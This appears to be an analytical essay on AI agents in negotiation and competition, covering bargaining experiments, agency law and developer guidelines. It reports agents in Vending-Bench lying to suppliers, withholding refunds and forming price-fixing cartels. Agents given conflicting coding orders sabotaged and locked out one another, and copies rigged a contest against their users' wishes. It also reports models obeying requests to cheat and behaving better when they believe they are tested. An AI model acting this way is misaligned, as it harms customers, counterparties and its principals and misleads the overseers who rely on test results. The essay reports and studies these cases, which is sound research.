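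| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Offers accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The agents were more accommodating than people, though some of the differences are uncertain. The difference in promises of troops was large and clear. The gap between people and the average agent in accepting offers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People were clearly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro at keeping agreements, but the gap between people and the average agent was well within the range of chance.

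Gemini accepted the most offers outright, promised the most troops and kept the most agreements, but still won about as often as people did. Accepting an offer carries little risk in this game, because a player can break the agreement later. Gemini was also less honest than its reliability suggests. Judging by its private reasoning, it sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average agent.

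Prompts inspired by the human players improved the average agent's results. Over a larger set of 162 starting positions, it won 22.2% of games with its original instructions and 30.9% when the researchers told it to propose deals that favoured itself more. The share of offers it accepted outright fell from 68.5% to 51.5%, but it still closed a deal in about 95% of its negotiations. It had evidently been settling for less than it could get, since asking for more lost it hardly any deals.

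Telling the agent to seek more troops from opponents raised its win rate by the same amount. It promised more help, but other players' promises to help it nearly doubled, from 0.29 to 0.56 per deal. A prompt encouraging deception produced the highest win rate, 32.7%, but that is only about three more wins over 162 games than either honest approach. Banning the agent from negotiating cut its win rate to 12.3%. The agent therefore needed to work with the other players, but it did better when it asked for more in return.

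These gains came from changing one player at a time, and the demanding agent played against accommodating AI agents. Because each game has only one winner, the agents could not all have improved in the same way.

In more conventional bargaining, the best agents now compare well with trained people. *PieArena* (2026) finds that frontier agents perform at the level of MBA students, based on 167 sessions with human negotiators at an elite business school and more than 25,000 negotiations by AI agents. A short announcement, *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, makes the stronger claim that the researchers' agents "outperform trained Yale MBAs in negotiation." Most people have no such training, so even an agent that bargained somewhat worse than an MBA student might get a better price than the person it represents would.

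### Kindness or lack of skill?

An agent may concede too much because it values the other side's gain, or because it doesn't know how to get a better deal. The person it represents loses the same amount either way, but the remedies differ. A more capable model should bargain more skilfully but might be just as generous.

The car negotiations in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a May 2026 study from Salesforce, point mainly to a lack of skill. Buyer and seller agents had to agree on ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They understood the lists but did not reliably use them to get better deals.

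Giving the list to the seller alone helped the buyer. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is an agent's ideal deal, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, which is small enough to be chance but gives no sign that the list helped the seller. Negotiations also failed more often, 22% of the time compared with 13% when neither side had a list.

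Sellers often let buyers have the car model or interior they wanted without charging for it. The final price differed by less than $1,000 on average between deals where the seller gave way on one of these features and deals where the buyer did. These sellers look like the bicycle buyer's agent that pays cash and asks for nothing in return.

Kindness does not explain it well, however. The same AI model played both roles, so a general concern for the other side should have appeared in both. Sellers moved towards what they thought the other side wanted, but buyers held back from it. The agents may instead have been imitating the way salespeople usually treat customers.

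The prices also suggest a lack of skill. The final price depended far more on the first price proposed than on how much the price mattered to either side. An agent that cared about both sides would have good reason to consider how much the price mattered to each.

The researchers had both agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not bring them closer to efficient deals, and among agents that had the lists, failures rose from 13% to 20%. They could describe a sensible exchange but could not carry one through a series of offers and replies. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

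Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives further examples of poor bargaining. One buyer hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent bought one for $900. In principle, an agent might do that deliberately because it gave enough weight to the seller's profit, but it could also do it because it had lost track of the budget. Seller agents that were less capable than the buyer's agent also made up to 14% less profit than when the two were equally capable, a loss that lack of skill explains more easily than cooperativeness does.

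The Risk experiment suggests a different problem, which is that the agents had some bargaining skill they were not using. They bargained better as soon as a prompt told them to ask for more. Their training as helpful assistants may have made them too ready to agree, or they may not have realised that pressing for more would help them win. Instructions had less effect in Anthropic's two markets, perhaps partly because the Risk prompts targeted specific weaknesses, while the employees in the first market used their own words, such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first."

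There is also more direct evidence that models are considerate towards one another. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models in seven settings and found that they often acted as if they cared about other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most, and was, for example, the most likely to support an agent under its direction that expressed distress.

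Cassel and colleagues stress that such behaviour does not prove that concern for the other model caused it. Opus 4.8 showed more regard when helping required less sacrifice, which suggests it might be less generous in a negotiation where every concession requires some. But it treated its own model family better than others, and it showed more regard for agents that expressed more distress. A buyer represented by such an agent might therefore do worse against a seller who used another Claude model, or whose agent expressed distress.

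Contests between AI models can't settle this question on their own, because a model can win by being more skilful or by giving less weight to its opponent's interests, and a win rate doesn't show which. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a Yale University comparison of five leading models. Yale says the analysis helps explain which model comes out ahead and why, but its announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

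A better test would change something that matters only to a kind agent. A buyer's agent could face the same sequence of offers twice, once from a struggling family and once from an automated clearance sale. If it conceded more to the family, it would be giving weight to their welfare, or at least to the description of them as struggling. If it conceded just as much to the clearance sale, it would more likely be bargaining badly.

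## May an agent be generous with someone else's interests?

A player who gives away $50 in a dictator game is giving their own money, but a buyer's agent that pays $50 more than it needs to because the seller would like the money is spending the buyer's. Unless the buyer agreed to this, the agent may have been disloyal, even if its reasons were kind.

### The duty of loyalty

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises the rules that American courts apply to human agents such as brokers and lawyers. Section 8.01 requires an agent to "act loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the agency relationship, and section 8.05 forbids it to use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes "or those of a third party." An agent can therefore break the rules without gaining anything for itself. For example,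 a buyer's agent that tells a hard-up seller the buyer would pay up to $80 has used the buyer's confidential information for the seller's benefit.

The same rules allow generosity that the principal wants. Under section 2.01, an agent has authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes it. If the principal consents, section 8.06 also excuses conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, provided the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the facts that matter. The consent can cover a single deal or a type of deal. If a café owner tells an agent to pay coffee growers more than the market price, paying more is loyal.

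The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so these duties don't automatically apply to software. But if courts applied its rule on apparent authority to AI agents, a business might have to honour a discount that its agent gave out of sympathy. Under that rule, a deal can bind the principal even if the agent had no permission to make it, provided the counterparty reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent has authority.

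### How lawyers treat the other side

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, apply the same idea to lawyers. The client decides the aims of the case and whether to accept a settlement. The lawyer pursues those aims and may not knowingly lie to the other side about a material fact, but doesn't have to care as much about the other side's result as about the client's. The rules expressly allow moral advice, so a lawyer who thinks a demand is cruel may tell the client so, but quietly settling for less would take the decision away from the client.

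Under the official comments on the rules, a claim about the lowest settlement a client would accept usually doesn't count as a statement of material fact, so the ban on lying doesn't cover it. A lawyer whose client would take $50,000 can therefore often say that the client won't go below $60,000.

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome, according to a Swedish account of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). Anthropic had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. Another open question was how often an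 agent should check with its user during a negotiation. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. Anthropic declined to comment, so all of this rests on unnamed sources.

A signed mandate would help to settle what the user has authorised, but it would not resolve conflicts of interest. Copies of one AI model may well represent both the buyer and the seller. Each copy has its own instructions, but they share the same training, and in Cassel and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for its own model family than for others. Law firms deal with a similar problem by turning clients away. The Model Rules generally treat one lawyer's conflict of interest as the whole firm's, so a firm can't normally represent both sides of a dispute.

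### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says that Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation, "but without representing their interests." Claude should also be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat agents with suspicion if they turn out to be hostile. It should treat instructions in another agent's messages as information, not as commands.

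*Claude's Constitution* separates principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from people whose interests merely deserve some weight, such as third parties in a conversation. It doesn't specify how much weight. Together with the passage on negotiation, this seems to mean that Claude should avoid harming the other side but should not treat a dollar for them as equal to a dollar for its principal.

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than the bar association holds lawyers. Claude should practically never lie or deliberately mislead anyone, though it may keep its opinions to itself. A Claude agent could decline to reveal a client's limit, but it could not invent a higher one. Part of the reason is strategic. Askell and Carlsmith describe Claude as being in an "unusually repeated game" because it deals with so many people, and a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can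 damage trust in all the others.

The rules are less clear for an agent that haggles on behalf of a shop. Anthropic counts both the shop, an operator (a business that builds on Claude), and the customer, a user, as principals. When their goals conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards the operator, unless this means actively harming users or deceiving them in ways that damage their interests. The agent may refuse a discount but may not lie about the goods. A human agent acting for both sides of a sale would have to tell both of them.

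OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganising the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Another is harm minimisation, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A third is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

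The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already showed concern for outsiders, with its goal of preventing "serious harm to users or others". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. As OpenAI describes it, care gives a model reason to notice that a seller is in difficulty, but doesn't require it to pay that seller more of the user's money.

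Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

### Constraints and weights

Honesty is a constraint on an agent. Constraints rule out certain actions, such as lying or making threats, however much the agent would gain from them. Generosity gives weight to the other side's payoff, and so changes which of the remaining actions the agent prefers.

In the used bicycle example, the buyer would pay up to $80 and the seller would accept $40. Suppose the buyer's agent has a payoff weight (b) of 1, so it gives the seller's gain no weight, but it may not lie or threaten. Every extra dollar on the price still counts as a full dollar lost, so the agent haggles as hard as it can within those limits. It can open at $45, point out a worn tyre, refuse to reveal the buyer's limit and walk away from a poor offer, but it can't invent a rival seller who is asking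 $42.

Constraints such as honesty can also cost the principal money. If inventing a rival offer would have brought the price down from $55 to $45, the agent's honesty costs the buyer $10. But the buyer has less reason to complain about losing that $10 than about the agent giving the seller $10. The buyer had no right to deceive the seller, and so could not pass that right on to an agent, whereas the buyer was entitled to keep the money the agent gave away.

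Constraints are also easier to disclose and check than generosity. A developer can announce that its agents don't lie, and a reviewer can catch a lie in a transcript. But a reviewer can't tell from a price of $55 alone whether the agent was kind, bargained badly or met a stubborn seller.

An agent can also be accommodating without being honest, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the Risk experiment. A principal or counterparty who wants honesty should therefore test for it directly.

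### When loyalty leaves everyone worse off

If every agent pushes only for its own principal, the principals may all lose, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With the same payoffs as before, consider an agent that gives weight b to its own principal's payoff and 1 − b to the other principal's. If its partner cooperates, the agent scores 3 by cooperating and 5b by defecting, so it cooperates if b is below 0.6. If its partner defects, it scores 5(1 − b) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates if b is below 0.8. An agent that weights both principals equally (b = 0.5) therefore cooperates whatever its partner does.

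| Agent A | Agent B | A's principal gets | B's principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 1 | 1 |
| Weighs both sides equally | Weighs both sides equally | 3 | 3 |
| Selfish | Weighs both sides equally | 5 | 0 |
| Selfish, keeps promises | Selfish, keeps promises | 3 | 3 |
| Selfish, breaks promises | Selfish, keeps promises and believes A | 5 | 0 |

Two principals each get 3 points if both their agents are caring and 1 if both are selfish, which is a good argument for building in some concern for the other side. But each principal would do even better by sending a selfish agent to meet a caring one, so neither has a reason to choose a caring agent unilaterally. The argument therefore supports a common rule, set by developers or by law, more than one agent acting on its own sympathies.

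Two selfish agents can also avoid the joint loss if they are constrained to keep their word. Each can promise to cooperate if the other does, and both principals then get 3. This fails if one agent lies, as the last row shows, but an enforceable contract would solve that problem, and such contracts already exist for most commercial deals.

Honesty does much less to protect people outside the deal. Two shops' agents could honestly agree to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. Or suppose a factory's agent and a haulier's agent agree on night deliveries, which save both companies money but wake nearby residents. If the deliveries are legal, rules against lying and coercion wouldn't prevent the deal. A constraint against serious harm would cover the worst cases, but for smaller harms the agents would need to give some weight to the residents' interests, or the law would need to protect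 them.

Concern for outsiders is easier to justify than concern for the counterparty. The seller of a bicycle can refuse a bad price, but the residents have no say in the delivery contract. Their sleep also doesn't belong to the factory, so an agent that protects it isn't giving away anything the factory owns. The distinction weakens when the counterparty is too desperate to realistically refuse.

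### A small favour

Suppose an AI agent is letting a flat for a landlord. The tenant has to leave their old home two days before the new lease begins and asks to move in early. Agreeing would cost the landlord $40 and save the tenant $600 in hotel and storage bills.

An agent that puts a weight of 0.6 on the landlord's payoff and 0.4 on the tenant's scores the favour at 0.4 × 600 − 0.6 × 40 = 216 points, so it agrees. Even with a weight of 0.9 on the landlord, the score is 24 points, and the agent still agrees without asking for anything in return. A selfish agent would refuse to do the favour for nothing, but it could offer the two days for $100, which would leave the landlord $60 better off and the tenant $500 better off. A loyal agent should look for that trade, which requires no generosity, before it grants the favour for free.

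Now suppose the tenant has no money to spare. The $40 belongs to the landlord, so the landlord has the best claim to decide. The agent can pass on the request and explain how much it would help. Many landlords would agree, since plenty of people in dictator games give money to strangers who can't give anything back. An agent that refused without asking could misrepresent the landlord as badly as one that agreed without asking. Loyalty therefore requires the agent to give the tenant as much weight as the landlord would want, rather than to use a payoff weight of 1.

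Asking every time is a nuisance, and Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary checking as a habit that makes Claude less useful. The landlord could instead give a standing instruction to grant any favour that costs less than $50. If the agent has no such instruction and can't reach the landlord in time, it has to judge from what the landlord has said and done before, and a cheap favour is easier to defend than an expensive one.

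One objection is that the landlord has a moral duty to help when helping costs so little. Even if that is true, few people would think a human letting agent may take the $40 from the landlord's account without permission. The agent could try to persuade the landlord, or pay the $40 with their own money. An AI agent can also try to persuade the landlord, but it usually has no money of its own.

A developer might also claim a say, because it sees the combined effect across its customers. If 100,000 landlords each granted one such favour, they would lose $4 million and their tenants would save $60 million, which is a strong reason to make small favours the default. But the developer could preserve much of that benefit while telling landlords about the default and letting them switch it off. If it didn't tell them, it would be giving its customers' money to other people without their knowledge.

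An agent can be considerate of others and still do nearly as well. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, according to Colliander, agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to help everyone get a book they liked.

### Spending more because the user can afford it

An agent might justify the early move by saying that a wealthy landlord won't miss $40. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues found in September that AI agents already spend more freely on behalf of people who seem to have money (*Et Tu, Brute?*, 2026). They had 13 models act as shopping assistants for 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. The models could look up a user's profile or read their emails. They then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral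 programmes.

In every category with enough valid results, eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to poorer users who had made the same request. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most. Its recommended flights cost $198 more on average for wealthy users than for poor ones, and its insurance plans cost $284 more a month. This may have been good service when the user had expressed no view about price, since a wealthy traveller might well prefer a more comfortable seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the more expensive options made those users worse off.

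Spending more of a wealthy user's money is much harder to defend when the user asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, although the same flights were available to both. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned considering anything besides price. Nobody had asked the agents to accept a higher fare, so they overspent without being generous to anyone.

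Priyanshu and colleagues' results show why a kind manner is poor evidence of loyalty. A wealthy Alex received five plausible flights with a reason for each, and would have had to see a poorer Alex's list to discover the difference. The study did not measure how friendly the agents were, so it can't show whether kinder agents are more or less loyal. An agent's conduct towards others is not much better evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard for other models in Cassel and colleagues' experiments, but it also adjusted its recommendations most to its own user's wealth.

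The experiment used invented people and single requests, whereas real users might notice and object. A possible practical remedy is for users to set a maximum price in dollars, which almost eliminated the gap between rich and poor for most of the capable models. The researchers suggest that models may interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can comfortably afford, while a dollar figure leaves little to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash still showed a gap when given a figure, so its users would need separate software to enforce the limit.

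## Does cooperation in simple games predict conduct when an AI is told to win?

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than any other model in Affonso's games, but when the testing company Andon Labs had it run a simulated business for profit, it lied to suppliers, withheld refunds from customers and organised its competitors into a cartel. This case counts against the assumption that a model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma will also be accommodating at work. People who would hire cooperative models as negotiators and people who fear that such models will be too soft both make that assumption.

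### Competing vending machines

The business was the one simulated in Vending-Bench, where GPT-5.1 had paid a supplier that no longer existed. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make money. It searches for suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

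Vending-Bench Arena adds competition. Several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and report a rival for unfair behaviour. Andon Labs scores each model separately.

Conduct in the Arena varied a great deal between the models released in 2026. The balances in the last column come from the solo version, where a model has no rivals:

| Model | Reported | Price-fixing with rivals | Average solo balance |
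|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organised a cartel | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | Formed cartels | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Never accepted an invitation | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Accepted invitations | Less than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Proposed cartels | Less than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | $11,182 |
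| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Rejected collusion about thirty times | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | None | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | None | $10,537 |

According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also won a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It was buying from others too, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed unpaid refunds among its successes.

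GPT-5.5 then beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without such methods. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) took its account from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs later confirmed that the competing prices GPT-5.5 had quoted to suppliers were real. Opus 4.7 earned about 45% more than GPT-5.5 in the solo version, so its defeat was not simply due to being worse at running a vending machine.

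#### Better behaviour and lower earnings

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and showed none of their deception. It earned much less than they did, but most of its losses had little to do with honesty. It often left its machine mostly empty, charged more for a Coke than its competitors and kept the price up after sales stopped.

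Two of Opus 4.8's other failures fit the critics' fears better. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It also showed the most regard for other models in Cassel and colleagues' experiments, and this concern for others may have made it easier to exploit. Poor memory is another possible cause, since Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort. At the highest setting, it wrote so much that it had to compress its records of earlier events more than twice as often.

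Fable 5 went back to lying to suppliers and began proposing cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 started every cartel but still finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In one, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

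#### Broken agreements and invented quotes

In the summer, Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Vending Times (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. But Opus 5 was the least reliable partner, breaking 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Vending Times also reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure comes from the solo version, where Opus 5 had no agreements to break, so it isn't evidence that breaking them made it more money.

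Some of these agreements also fixed prices, and a seller who breaks a price-fixing agreement by charging less benefits its customers. The 11 broken promises therefore count against Opus 5's reliability as a business partner, but their effect on the public could be good or bad depending on what it had promised.

None of the models in the September round colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Another time, it took the prices it had paid, lowered them by about a fifth, and presented the results as a previous distributor's price list.

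GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It won three of the four Arena games, with an average balance of $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Individual lies earned money, but GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had made $15,515 in the solo version, more than any of the three.

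The matrix games, in which players choose from a short list of moves with known payoffs, did not predict these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in Affonso's games. In the vending simulation, Sonnet 4.5 rejected collusion in favour of what it called its "honest strategy", while Opus 4.6 set up a cartel. Andon Labs gives only short extracts from Sonnet 4.5's reasoning and no rate of refusal, so this comparison is more an illustration than a measurement. It is also one of the few cases in which the same two models have taken both kinds of test.

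### Cooperation at the customers' expense

A cartel is not a departure from cooperation as the matrix games measure it. Suppose two vending machines stand side by side, and each can of drink costs its seller $1. A hundred customers come by each day. Eighty of them would pay up to $2 for a can and twenty would pay up to $1.80. They buy from the cheaper machine, or divide evenly between the two if the prices are equal. The daily profits are:

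| | B charges $2.00 | B charges $1.60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $2.00** | $40 each | A gets $0, B gets $60 |
| **A charges $1.60** | A gets $60, B gets $0 | $30 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and charging $2.00 is the cooperative move. It raises the sellers' joint profit from $60 to $80. The eighty customers who still buy pay 40 cents more each, or $32 in total. The other twenty each go without a can they valued at 20 cents more than the lower price, a total loss of $4. Customers therefore lose $36, while the sellers gain only $20.

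For an agent that gave its rival's profit as much weight as its own, the best outcome would be for both machines to charge $2.00. If it gave the customers the same weight too, the best price for both would be $1.60. A standard matrix game has no customers, so researchers can't use it to tell these two agents apart.

A completely selfish agent might also hold the price at $2.00, since it faces the same rival every day. Undercutting would earn it an extra $20 today, but if the rival responded by charging $1.60 from then on, the agent would lose $10 a day and the gain would be gone after two more days. The cartels in the Arena are therefore weak evidence that the models cared about their rivals.

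The habit of retaliating, which makes Anthropic's models hard to exploit, also helps them enforce a cartel. When one rival cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that it and another seller had deeper reserves and would outlast the rival in a price war. It promised to hold its own prices if the rival reversed the cut. This is close to tit-for-tat, and it works just as well against a seller whose lower prices benefit customers. In one run, Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to collude.

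Agents don't need much encouragement to collude. In multiagent experiments published in August, Anthropic placed three to eight profit-maximising agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. In the textbook version, sellers meet once and undercut one another until the price falls to roughly their cost. Anthropic's agents met repeatedly, and all had the same wholesale cost. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

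Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. A company could not prevent this by forbidding its pricing agent to contact competitors, and a regulator would find no agreement in the agents' messages.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would not harm any customers. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's rewards. The similarity between copies of a model can help them fix prices without communicating, but it can also lead them all to abandon useful cooperation at once.

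### Conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested agents that had incompatible instructions but, unlike sellers in a market, did not know at first that the others existed. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine in a new programming language, and assigned each copy a different language. It observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

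Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted, removed their malicious code, apologised and asked a human to step in. A copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program.

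With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours, although both models had been among the most cooperative in Affonso's games.

The two results are compatible because a matrix game gives players information that the agents in Anthropic's experiment had to discover. A player in a matrix game is told the available moves, what each outcome is worth to both sides, and that the partner is another player with its own interests. The agents had to work all of this out from a program that kept changing while they worked on it. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 failed because they seldom considered what the other agents were trying to do. Even an agent that is willing to cooperate will probably not do so if it mistakes a colleague for a saboteur.

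Mythos 5's truces raise a question about whether its copies were loyal to their users. In several runs, the copies agreed to a contest to keep whichever version of the program ran best. The copy working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned what their own users had asked for. This was better than four hours of sabotage, but those two users might have wanted to make that decision themselves. Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5, also often locked the others out before making peace.

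### Requests to cheat

Nobody asked the models in these experiments to lie or sabotage anything. Köbis and colleagues studied what happens when someone does ask, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In their main task, die rolls were reported for pay, and higher numbers paid more. Participants could have an agent report for them, which was sometimes a person and sometimes a language model.

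When told to cheat as much as possible, the language models were far more likely than the human agents to comply. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Models that are generous with their own imaginary points may therefore be more willing than a person to cheat for a principal, because being helpful to the principal conflicts with being fair to everyone else.

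The form of the instruction also affected the participants who gave it. They asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal between accuracy and profit than when they had to specify what the agent should report. Telling an agent that only its bank balance counts is a similarly general instruction. The owner of a vending business can give it without asking for an invented price list, and may never find out that the agent sent one.

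### Simulated nuclear crises

The highest-stakes game so far is in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each turn, they could signal their intentions and then choose an action ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the signal. Earlier research on how AI might affect nuclear deterrence had mostly relied on reasoning or surveys.

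At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. Full strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. Threats led to further escalation more often than to concessions. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the more cooperative models in Affonso's study, followed the same pattern.

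Time pressure also changed conduct. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This resembles the fall in cooperation that many models show in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where the stakes are much lower than in a nuclear exchange.

The sample is small, at twenty-one games between three models, and the games were simulations with no real lives at stake. The models also had full authority to launch, whereas an adviser would only make recommendations that officials could ignore. The result is still a reason to doubt that a model that cooperates in simple games will be a calming influence in a crisis.

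### Three explanations

Instructions seem to explain only part of the gap between the games and the simulations. A model that cooperates by default might become ruthless when told that only money counts, and agents in the Risk experiment did bargain harder as soon as they were prompted to ask for more. But models given the same instruction in Vending-Bench behaved differently. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, GPT-5.5 refused every invitation and GPT-6 Astra never lied. In the newsroom, Claudius gave away a PlayStation despite orders to make a profit.

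Some dispositions also persist where they are useless. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) had eleven models play thirty rounds of a battle royale, a game with a single winner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling the others where it was. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the games. Liang works for OpenRouter, a company that offers access to hundreds of models, and ran the contest as a demonstration, but trying to win seems unlikely to explain Sonnet 4.6's behaviour.

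A second explanation is that the models can tell they are dealing with simulated people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest scheme, seemingly because the designers might have programmed penalties, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. By November, models recognised the test itself. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper on Vending-Bench, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and mistook customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth.

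This explanation does not easily account for why models cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where the points are no more real than the customers in Vending-Bench. Perhaps models treat the two as different kinds of test. The prisoner's dilemma looks like a test of character, while Vending-Bench is explicitly a test of making money, and a model could be trying to give each examiner what the examiner wants.

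One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change how it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, a model behaves better when it believes its conduct is being tested, and good scores on tests of cooperation would overstate how well it behaves in a job.

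It is hard to tell how far this distorts other results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about whether this made the choices better or worse.

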